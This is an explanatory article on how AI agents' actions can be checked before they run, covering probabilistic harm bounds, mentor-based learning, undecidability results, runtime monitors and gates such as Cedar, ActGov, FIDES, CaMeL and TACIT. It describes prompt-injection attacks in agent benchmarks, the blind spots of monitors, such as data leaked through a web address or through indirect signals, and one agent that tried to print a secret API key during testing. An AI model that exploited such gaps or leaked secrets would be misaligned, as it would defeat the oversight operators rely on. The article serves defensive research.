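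With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. The gate presumably refuses nearly everything in that range, so an agent with this guarantee would probably not be useful. At larger values of α, the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true probability of harm of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

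One comparison gate used the true probability of harm, which a real agent would not know. It prevented nearly all deaths when the risk limit C was small, but at C = 0.1 the agent often died even though every estimate was correct. The limit applies to each action separately, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

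### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A practical gate can't list every theory about the world and weigh each one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, proposes training a neural network to estimate the result of that weighing directly. The network, called the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true given the evidence. A separate program asks the Predictor about a proposed action and blocks the action if the predicted harm is too high.

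The training data distinguish facts from claims. A web page's claim that a script is harmless enters the data as "this page claimed the script is harmless", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The same would apply to an agent's stored note that a folder is disposable.

The gate divides the odds of harm from acting by the odds of harm from abstaining, then checks the logarithm of that ratio against a limit. If acting has a 2% chance of harm and abstaining has a 1% chance, the ratio is about 2. If skipping a security update is riskier than installing it, the ratio is below 1 and the update passes. A limit based only on the risk of acting could block the update.

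The 2026 gate is less cautious than the 2024 bound because it uses the Predictor's estimate of the average risk across theories, with a margin for approximation error, rather than the risk under the worst plausible theory. For the clean-up script, a perfect Predictor would return an average of 0.035. The gate's safety guarantee is relative to the best conclusion from the available evidence, not to the actual world. The paper leaves open whether that evidence is good enough to reveal the relevant hazards, which is the main difficulty with a risk nobody understands yet.

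Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on a different risk, the chance that training produces a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained candidates with similar prediction errors, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million.

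They argue that the share is tiny because a complicated harm would require matching errors on many questions. They don't expect training to raise it much, because the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement. The guarantee also does not cover prompt injection or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

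### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that avoids disasters its designers can't define. The agent considers every world model that runs within some limit on computing time and memory. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the course of action with the best worst-case reward among those models.

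The agent also has a mentor, a person or a known safe program that can choose an action in its place. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent picks a world model and a guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to how plausible they are. It defers if the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case reward of zero. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero.

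The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, for example the first deletion of a backup, one of the agent's world models matches the real world exactly until the event happens, and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can count against this model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model and gives deleting a backup a worst-case value of zero. It then does something else or defers to the mentor, even if nobody has told it that deleting backups is bad.

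The chance that the agent never causes the event on its own is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's prior and c is the doomsday model's prior divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because the evidence from that period raises the weight on the true model.

The theorem applies to harmless first-time events as well as harmful ones. An agent pessimistic enough to leave the backups alone may also refuse to compress a photo if nobody has compressed one before. A related result is that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take. It can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two options, one of which gives twice the reward,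 and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time.

The true model must be among those the agent considers, a requirement that is much easier to meet with so many models than with three theories about a script. But the calculation is possible only for very simple sets of models. The performance results also apply only in the long run, with no estimate of how long that is. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

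### How often must an agent ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor for help instead of weighing theories. At each step it sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances across all steps. The agent never observes the chances, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

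Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step shrink towards zero. An agent can meet that standard and still make a growing number of mistakes, so the standard is inadequate when a single mistake can be fatal. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor about a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost surely causes a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many kinds, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one kind from an answer about another.

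Suppose an agent takes a million steps spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation and asks 1,000 questions. It still has no guidance on at least 9,000 of those kinds. If it guesses wrongly half the time in those situations, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Even if each wrong choice has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one altogether is about 1 in 77,000 (e<sup>−11.25</sup>).

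The second theorem shows that the agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is learnable. The agent must know a class of rules that includes the mentor's, and the class must exclude rules made up of endless unrelated cases. (Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if an opponent can't choose the exact situations.) Then both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help approach zero.

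The algorithm that achieves this has two parts. The first limits the number of mistakes by assigning a weight to each candidate rule, having the agent ask the mentor at random moments, and lowering the weight of rules that conflict with the answers. The second limits how dangerous each mistake can be by making the agent ask whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar enough situation.

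The second part works only if an action that was right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. The assumption replaces the Bayesian requirement to include the true theory, and it needs far less computing. In a later paper, they give the example of a doctor who sees a 3 mm spot on one X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot on another. The two spots probably carry similar risks. Similarity is harder to judge with computer commands. Two delete commands may differ by one character in the path, but one removes a temporary folder and the other removes a customer's records. The measure of similarity would have to treat such commands as very different.

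The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, since an agent that copies a careless mentor can be just as careless and still have no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. Their mentor also chooses actions rather than approving somebody else's. Cohen and Hutter note that a person who would never wander into a disaster may still fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to one. These theorems therefore don't apply to a gate that relies on reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who were approving actions and missed most of the dangerous commands.

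### Getting work done when mistakes are permanent

The 2024 theorems don't rule out an agent that avoids catastrophe by doing nothing useful, unless the mentor's choices are also useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards when some actions can't be undone. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two doors that it can't tell apart beforehand. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help.

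Some earlier definitions of regret missed this problem because they measured the agent's performance only in the situations it reached. An agent that had gone through the wrong door would count as successful, because nothing it did there could improve its rewards. The 2025 paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so choosing the wrong door counts against the agent at every later step.

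If local generalization and the same kind of learnability condition hold, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. This holds even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. The proof shows that any algorithm with the earlier guarantee against catastrophe, whatever the source of danger, must also lead the agent to situations nearly as good as the mentor's.

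The agent may have to ask for a very long time, though. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, it asks a question on at most T<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup> of its steps, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and a million steps, this bound is about 3%. With 10 dimensions it is 53%, and bringing it down to 1% would take 10<sup>44</sup> steps. Describing a real agent's situation, including its files, messages and permissions, would probably take many more than 10 dimensions.

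Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It asks too many questions, and it needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will not ask for help, and may make the mistake that the mentor would have prevented. They expect that starting the agent with a record of past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions, because it would not have to learn everything by asking.

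## Why must a reliable checker reject some safe actions?

Many of an agent's actions are programs, such as the clean-up script on the shared drive. A script's text and input determine what it will do, so a gate could in principle work out whether the script is safe before it runs, without a probability estimate or a mentor. Programmers have used such checkers for decades. Every reliable checker rejects some harmless programs, and a theorem from 1951 shows that better engineering can't change this.

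### How a type checker works

The most familiar checkers are type checkers, whose rules state which types of value each operation accepts. *Reasoning about Programs*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a function that adds 3 to a number. If a programmer calls the function with the text "x", the checker reports an error before the program runs. Without the checker, the mistake would appear only when the program reached the addition, perhaps while a customer was using it.

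The rules also cover conditionals, which choose between two branches. A typical rule accepts "if A then B else C" only if A is a true-or-false value and B and C have the same type. *Ill-Typed Programs Don't Evaluate* gives a harmless program that breaks this rule:

`if true then 1 else (1, 1)`

The condition is always true, so the program returns 1 and never reaches the pair (1, 1). Many type checkers reject it anyway, because a number and a pair have different types. *Types*, a chapter in the Software Foundations textbook series, describes typing as a conservative approximation, since the rules do not depend on what happens when the program runs.

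A language designer could add a special rule for conditions that consist of the word "true", but a condition such as "2 + 2 = 4" would still require the checker to do arithmetic. Each extra rule lets the checker accept more harmless programs, but a condition can depend on any computation, including one that takes years or never ends.

### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run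 forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. For example, no gate can determine for every script whether it will delete something. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a gate can easily check whether a script contains the word "delete".

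To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a script deletes the legal folder. Take any program T and any input I, and write a script with two steps:

1. Run T on I in isolation, where it can't touch any files.
2. Delete the legal folder.

The script reaches the second step only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on the script would show whether T stops on I. Turing and Church proved that nothing can do this for every T and I. The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour, with a different second step.

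Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is both sound and complete for such a property, because that checker would decide the property. A sound checker that always answers must therefore reject some safe programs. It must in fact reject infinitely many, because if it wrongly rejected only a thousand, somebody could add those thousand to a list of exceptions and obtain a perfect checker.

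Designers can instead give up one of the other two requirements. A checker that doesn't always answer may run forever on some programs, so the gate needs a time limit. A default-deny gate would block whatever is still undecided when the time runs out. An unsound checker lets some errors through. The designers of the programming language Dart chose unsound rules for some types because they thought sound ones went against programmers' intuition.

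The theorem doesn't show how much the rejected programs matter. Often a programmer can replace one with an equivalent that the checker accepts, just as "1" does the same job as the conditional above. A sound checker is practical if most of the useful programs it rejects have an acceptable equivalent that is easy to find.

### Permissions that can spread

A gate that only looks up permissions doesn't have to predict what any program will do, but it may not avoid the problem, because permissions change. An agent that can share folders or create accounts can pass rights on to others, who may pass them on again. Before granting a right, an operator would want to know where it could end up.

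*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this question using a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each file. Each cell lists the user's or process's rights over the file. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes users and files. For example, Sam creates two files and, as their owner, gives Joe the right to run one and read the other. A right leaks if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell that didn't have it before.

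The commands contain no loops or arithmetic, yet Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each user represents one square of the tape, owns the user representing the next square, and holds a right that stands for the symbol in its own square. One more right marks the machine's position and current state, and each command carries out one move. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

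An algorithm can decide whether some simpler permission systems are safe. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered these systems unrealistic. Creating a file and recording its owner, for example, already takes two changes. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. The question is also decidable if the number of users and files is capped, as it must be on any real computer, but the general method probably takes exponential time.

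Harrison and colleagues thought their result shouldn't discourage people who verify operating systems, but that they would have to consider restricted or individual cases. An operator can likewise choose permission rules simple enough to analyse, or refuse any grant whose consequences nobody can work out, which will mean refusing some harmless grants.

### What a gate can learn by watching

Another option is to watch the agent act and step in when it is about to break a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes each step of a run and can stop the run before the next step. Such a monitor can use only what has happened so far, not what will happen later or what could have happened instead. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation can be detected at a definite point and nothing afterwards could correct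 it. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, a narrower use of "safety" than the everyday one.

"Send no messages after reading a file" is such a rule. The monitor starts in a state where it allows every action. Once the agent reads a file, the monitor switches to a second state, where it blocks any attempt to send a message.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "If a customer pays, the seller must eventually deliver", because however long the customer has waited, delivery could still come. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. If the rule set a deadline in seconds, there would be a definite moment when the seller broke it, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor stopped the seller.

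A ban on leaking secrets fails for a different reason. Suppose an agent reads the payroll sheet and then posts "meeting at 3" in the team channel. Whether the message reveals anything about the payroll depends on what the agent would have posted if the figures had been different, and a monitor sees only the run that happened. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead. Banning all messages after a file has been read would stop the agent from leaking the payroll by message, but it would also block a harmless "finished" after the agent tidied the drive. A faster or cleverer monitor would block it too, because it would still lack information about other possible runs.

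Later researchers showed that monitors can enforce somewhat more if they can also suppress or insert actions. But every monitor depends on an accurate list of the actions its rule covers. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the rule works only if "send" covers them all. For example, an agent could send data to a stranger by opening a web address that contains the data.

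### Does undecidability rule out safe AI?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody could keep an AI system far more intelligent than any human under control. They assume that the system can run any computation and takes the state of the world as its input. Their proof uses the same two-step script as above, but with an instruction that harms humans instead of one that deletes the legal folder. No checker can always tell whether such a script will do harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

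The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it concerns a very demanding kind of containment. The checker must be both sound and complete, meaning that it blocks the system whenever the system would harm humans and lets it act in all other cases. A default-deny gate may block harmless actions, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

A gate that checks each action can also handle the script in the proof without predicting anything. It can let the first step run, however long that takes, and block the harmful instruction if the script ever reaches it. The gate only has to recognise the instruction as harmful. That is easy in the proof, where the instruction is explicit, but may be very hard in the physical world. Undecidability becomes a problem again if the gate must approve a whole script at once, for example because the script will run on a machine where the gate can't stop individual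 steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered the reply that people could run only programs they can verify. They answered that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that an AI system working on epidemics or climate change couldn't work within such limits. They may be right, but this is a prediction about which programs will be useful, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. Someone can write a program in an unrestricted language and still prove what that particular program does.

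No general method for the halting problem exists, but people can still find proofs for particular programs. For example, some Turing machines with only five working states are very hard to analyse, and the longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

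### Programs that carry their own proofs

Finding a proof can take years, while checking one is routine work for a computer. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described in 1997 how to use this difference to run a stranger's program safely. The method has five steps:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, which states what each kind of instruction may do and what a program can take for granted when it starts.
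2. The program's author uses the policy to turn the code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program can't break the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The owner's computer derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
5. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

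*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) illustrates the method with a table inside an operating system. Each entry has a tag and a data field. A program may read both parts of its own entry but may change the data only if the tag is not zero.

Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if the tag is zero, and otherwise changes the data. The program's author derives the formula by working backwards from the end. Changing the data requires the data field to be writable, but because of the earlier test, this has to hold only if the tag is not zero. Reading the tag requires the tag to be readable. The whole formula is "the tag is readable, and if the tag is not zero, the data field is writable". The policy guarantees exactly this, so the proof takes only a few lines. If the author had left out the test, the formula would require the data field to be writable whatever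 the tag is. The author couldn't prove that, because it doesn't follow from the policy.

The owner doesn't have to trust the program's author. If an attacker alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered program also obeys the policy. The owner must still trust the policy and the software that derives the formula and checks the proof, but the proof checker can be very small. Necula estimated that a simple version would take a couple of pages of code.

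Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Each filter's proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in a standard system that checked every memory access while running.

The proofs were easy to find because the filters contained no loops. For a program with loops, somebody has to find a statement that stays true on every pass, and Necula considered this the main difficulty. He doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size, and thought it more promising to have the proofs produced by compilers, which translate code for the machine. An author who can't find a proof can also change the program. For example, if a program reads the tenth item of a list that might be shorter, adding a check of the list's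 length makes the read easy to prove safe, though it slows the program slightly.

Rice's theorem also applies to proof-carrying code. If every safe script had a proof, anyone could decide whether a script will ever delete the legal folder by simulating the script and searching through all possible proofs at the same time. Either the simulation would reach the deletion or the search would find a proof that it never happens. No method can always decide this, so any fixed set of sound rules leaves some safe scripts without a proof, and a gate that requires proofs will always refuse them.

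### Rust and its escape hatch

Programmers who use Rust, a language for operating systems and other software that needs close control of the computer's memory, work with a strict checker. In languages such as C, a program can keep using a piece of memory after giving it up, or change data while another part of the program is relying on it, and attackers often exploit these mistakes. Rust's compiler includes a borrow checker, which allows either one part of the program to change a piece of data or any number of parts to read it, but not both at once.

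The checker also rejects some programs that obey this rule. Huey (2026), in *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*, gives a common example. A function looks up a key in a table and returns access to the value if it finds one. Otherwise, it adds a default value and returns access to that. This is safe because when the lookup fails, nothing else is using the table. But the standard checker treats the access from a successful lookup as lasting until the end of the function, even on the branch where the lookup failed. It therefore rejects the function as if it changed the table while something else was using it. Programmers get around this by looking up the key twice, or by having the check done while the program runs.

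Rust's developers have made the checker less strict over time. They phased out the first version in 2019 in favour of one that accepts more programs. An even more precise design, Polonius, was too slow to use on some programs. A reduced version, Polonius Alpha, accepts the table function because it tracks which branch the program has taken. It rarely slows compilation by much, though in the worst case Huey reports, compilation took two to three times as long. It still rejects some safe programs, including one that moves along a chain of linked items and sometimes stays on the same item.

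A less strict checker is an improvement only if it remains sound. The Rust Project's *Stabilize and model Polonius Alpha* includes fixing the remaining known soundness problems in its plan for 2026. In August the developers turned on the new checker in Rust's experimental version, partly so that users could find unsafe programs it wrongly accepts. They aimed to include it in the stable version by the end of the year, but Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026) doesn't list it among the main features of the November release.

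Some necessary code, such as code that communicates directly with hardware, relies on operations that the compiler can't verify. In Rust, a programmer can put this code in a block marked "unsafe", which permits a few of these unverifiable operations but leaves most of the checks on, including the borrow checker. The marking also shows reviewers where to look. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of the Rust code in Android, Google's operating system for phones, is in unsafe blocks.

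By November 2025, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The bug was in unsafe Rust, and Google fixed it before release. If unsafe Rust were as error-prone as C and C++, Android's roughly 200,000 lines of it should have contained about 200 such vulnerabilities. The comparison probably makes Rust look somewhat safer than it is, because people have had many more years to find bugs in the older code. A rate based on a single bug is also very imprecise, but even 5 vulnerabilities per million lines would be 1/200 of the rate for C and C++.

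Rust's strictness doesn't seem to have slowed Google's programmers down. Changes written in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Programmers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The two groups overlapped considerably, but Google didn't assign the work at random, so differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. Rust programmers also have an advantage over an agent in the middle of a task, because the compiler rejects their code before anyone depends on it and they have time to rewrite it.

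## How can an agent's action be proved safe before it runs?

Several systems check an agent's actions before they run, and some of these checks rest on mathematical proofs. The weakest proofs show only that the gate's rules are consistent, while the strongest cover everything a program could do with a secret file. In each case the operator still has to trust something unproved, such as the labels on the data or the checking software.

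### Rules that block by default

AgentCore Gateway, a product of Amazon's cloud-computing division AWS, controls which calls AI agents can make. Operators write its rules in Cedar, a language AWS developed for deciding who may do what. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies every call unless a "permit" policy matches it, and a matching "forbid" policy overrides any permits.

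AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an online shop whose agent can apply bulk discounts. The policy permits a discount if the customer has platinum status and the order is for at least 50 items, with no limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the model can't alter. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the gateway can enforce the minimum of 50 but can't verify that the customer ordered that many.

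The gateway only has to evaluate these conditions to decide on a single call, while the proofs concern the policies themselves. Cedar has no loops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and a computer can work out exactly which requests a set of policies allows. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that turns policies into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver searches for a request that one set of policies allows and another refuses. If no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent. The translation is sound and complete, which is possible only because the language is limited.

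The solver catches mistakes that people easily miss. In one of AWS's examples, a shop blocks discounts on limited editions, and a developer changes the rule so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused, even though the extra condition looks stricter. But the solver can't check whether a policy matches what the shop intended. If somebody types a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the policy is still consistent.

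Cedar's one departure from default-deny is that it ignores any policy that causes an error while the gateway is evaluating it. Ignoring a permit leaves the call blocked, but ignoring a forbid can let the call through. AWS reduces this risk by checking policies in advance against a list of the available tools and their parameters.

Cedar's designers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove important properties of the language (*Cedar*, 2024). An operator still has to trust that the working software, written in Rust, matches the Lean model. The operator also has to make sure that every call goes through the gateway and that each tool does what its description says.

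### Checking the rules against every case

A solver can also check rules against a safety requirement. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed call and its context to a fixed set of facts, such as whether the call sends data out, whether the task permits the tool, and where an argument came from. Each fact has only a few possible values, so the number of combinations is finite and a solver can cover them all. For each requirement, the solver looks for a combination where the rules' decision would break that requirement.

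Suppose the agent must never send data to an address it found in untrusted text. If the rules allow email for a task without checking where the address came from, the solver returns a counterexample in which the task permits email, the address is untrusted, and the rules allow the call. A language model then proposes a revised rule, and the solver checks again. When the solver finds no more counterexamples, a person reviews the rules and the gate starts using them, without running the solver while the agent is working.

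Ordinary code can establish most of the facts, but ActGov uses a language model for those that require reading text. The proof shows that the rules handle an untrusted address correctly once the model has labelled it as untrusted, but not that the model will label it correctly.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, give the model less influence. Their agent must state what it will do in a fixed format, including the tool, the target and the amount, and the gate checks these claims against records on its own server. The gate blocks the call if it finds a contradiction and sends it to a person if information is missing. The agent's claims can never give it new permissions. The gate gave the intended result in all 136 test scenarios, which the researchers wrote themselves.

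Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains planted instructions. Across four models, these attacks succeeded in 3% to 7% of cases without a gate and in none with ActGov. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell from 65–88% to 61–76%.

ActGov's rules worked badly on unfamiliar tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, an agent completed 77% of tasks without a gate and 60% with rules developed on similar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks.

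### When every step is allowed

Checking calls one at a time misses a leak that takes two steps. Suppose the agent on the shared drive is allowed to read the payroll sheet, because somebody asked it for the total, and to post in a channel that contractors can see. Each call passes the check, but together they can show the salaries to the contractors. Sandboxing, which confines the agent to certain files and network addresses, doesn't prevent this, because both steps stay within those limits.

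A monitor like Schneider's can record that the agent has read the sheet and block every later message, but then it also blocks harmless ones like "finished". A more precise gate would have to determine whether the message contains anything from the sheet. That is hard when the agent is a language model, since anything it has read can affect anything it writes.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches labels to data. One label lists the people who may read an item, and another records whether the item comes from a trusted source. Anything derived from several items gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

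The gate can then enforce two rules. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents, and an action with consequences may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. But once the model reads an email from a stranger, all its later decisions count as untrusted, so the second rule blocks most of what it might do next.

FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. If a user asks the agent to send the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack, the email tool stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model passes to the messaging tool. If the user wants a summary, a second model with no tools reads the emails and puts the summary in another variable. When the plan depends on what an email says, FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, so the email can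 affect the plan by only one bit of information. The operator decides whether that much influence is acceptable.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking stops direct flows, in which secret data ends up in the message itself. Information can still leak indirectly. For example, if an agent books a budget meeting only when the payroll exceeds a limit, anyone who sees the calendar learns something about the payroll, even though the invitation contains no figures. Preventing this would mean blocking all public actions after the agent reads a secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive. The guarantee also requires someone to label each source of data correctly.

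With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Hiding data in variables also made the policies less of a burden. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with the stronger o1 model.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, settles the agent's whole plan before any outside data arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a Python program to do the task. A second model, which has no tools, processes emails and other outside text when the program calls for it. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the operator's policies.

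Suppose a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a particular employee. The planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result. Nothing in the notes can add another step. The notes can affect which branch the program takes, but only among branches the planner has already written.

This guarantee covers which calls the agent can make but not the quality of the data in them, so the summary may still be wrong or misleading. CaMeL's policies can restrict where data goes, as in FIDES. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the guarantee for a single agent doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents that each use CaMeL.

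Measurements of how much work CaMeL prevents differ widely. In its developers' own AgentDojo tests, an agent using the model o4-mini completed between 62.5% of tasks (banking) and 81.4% (office work). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% in travel. Zhang and colleagues later ran CaMeL alongside their own system on half of AgentDojo, without attacks:

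| Model | No gate | CaMeL | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% | 18.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% | 22.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 20.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 30.6% | 61.2% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result. With CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The developers of competing systems ran both comparisons and had to adapt CaMeL to their own test set-ups, which may have made it perform worse. The true loss in task completion probably lies between their figures and those of CaMeL's developers, and depends heavily on how well the planning model writes programs.

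Some tasks don't suit the design. If a user asks an agent to do everything on today's to-do list, nobody can write the plan before reading the list. In many AgentDyn tasks, the agent has to find out what to act on as it goes, and CaMeL completed none of these with any of the four models.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally. Data policies are also hard to write for such agents, because a click doesn't have a clear meaning like "send this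 file to this address" does, and its effect depends on what is on the screen.

### TACIT: permissions as values in a program

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee by having a compiler check the agent's code. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent writes a short program in the programming language Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly. The compiler checks the program's types before any of it runs. If the check fails, the agent receives the error messages and can try again.

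TACIT is built on capabilities, which are values in a program that give access to something, such as a file, a network connection or the screen. Code can write to a file only if it holds the capability for that file, and it cannot forge one. Operating systems have used capabilities for decades. Scala 3 also records them in types by including in each value's type a capture set, which lists the capabilities the value might use.

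For example, a function that takes some text and writes it to the file `f` has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`

`String` is the type of the input, `Unit` means the function returns no useful result, and `{f}` is the capture set. A function of type `String -> String` has an empty capture set, so it is pure, meaning it can compute a result from its input but can't write, print or send anything.

TACIT protects secrets by allowing only pure functions to touch them. When the agent's program reads a file from a protected folder, it receives the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which it can't open. It can only hand a function to the wrapper's `map` method. The method applies the function to the contents and puts the result in a new wrapper. The compiler accepts this line, which trims a secret text and converts it to capitals:

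`secret.map(_.trim.toUpperCase)`

It rejects this one, which an agent wrote during testing:

`githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }`

Printing requires a capability, so the function's capture set isn't empty, and `map` doesn't accept it. The compiler checks this without any information about the file or the agent's intentions, so the result holds whatever the file contains.

Like any sound type checker, the compiler also rejects some harmless programs. A function that only prints "done" inside `map` would fail to compile, although it reveals nothing about the key. The agent can easily fix this by moving the message outside `map`.

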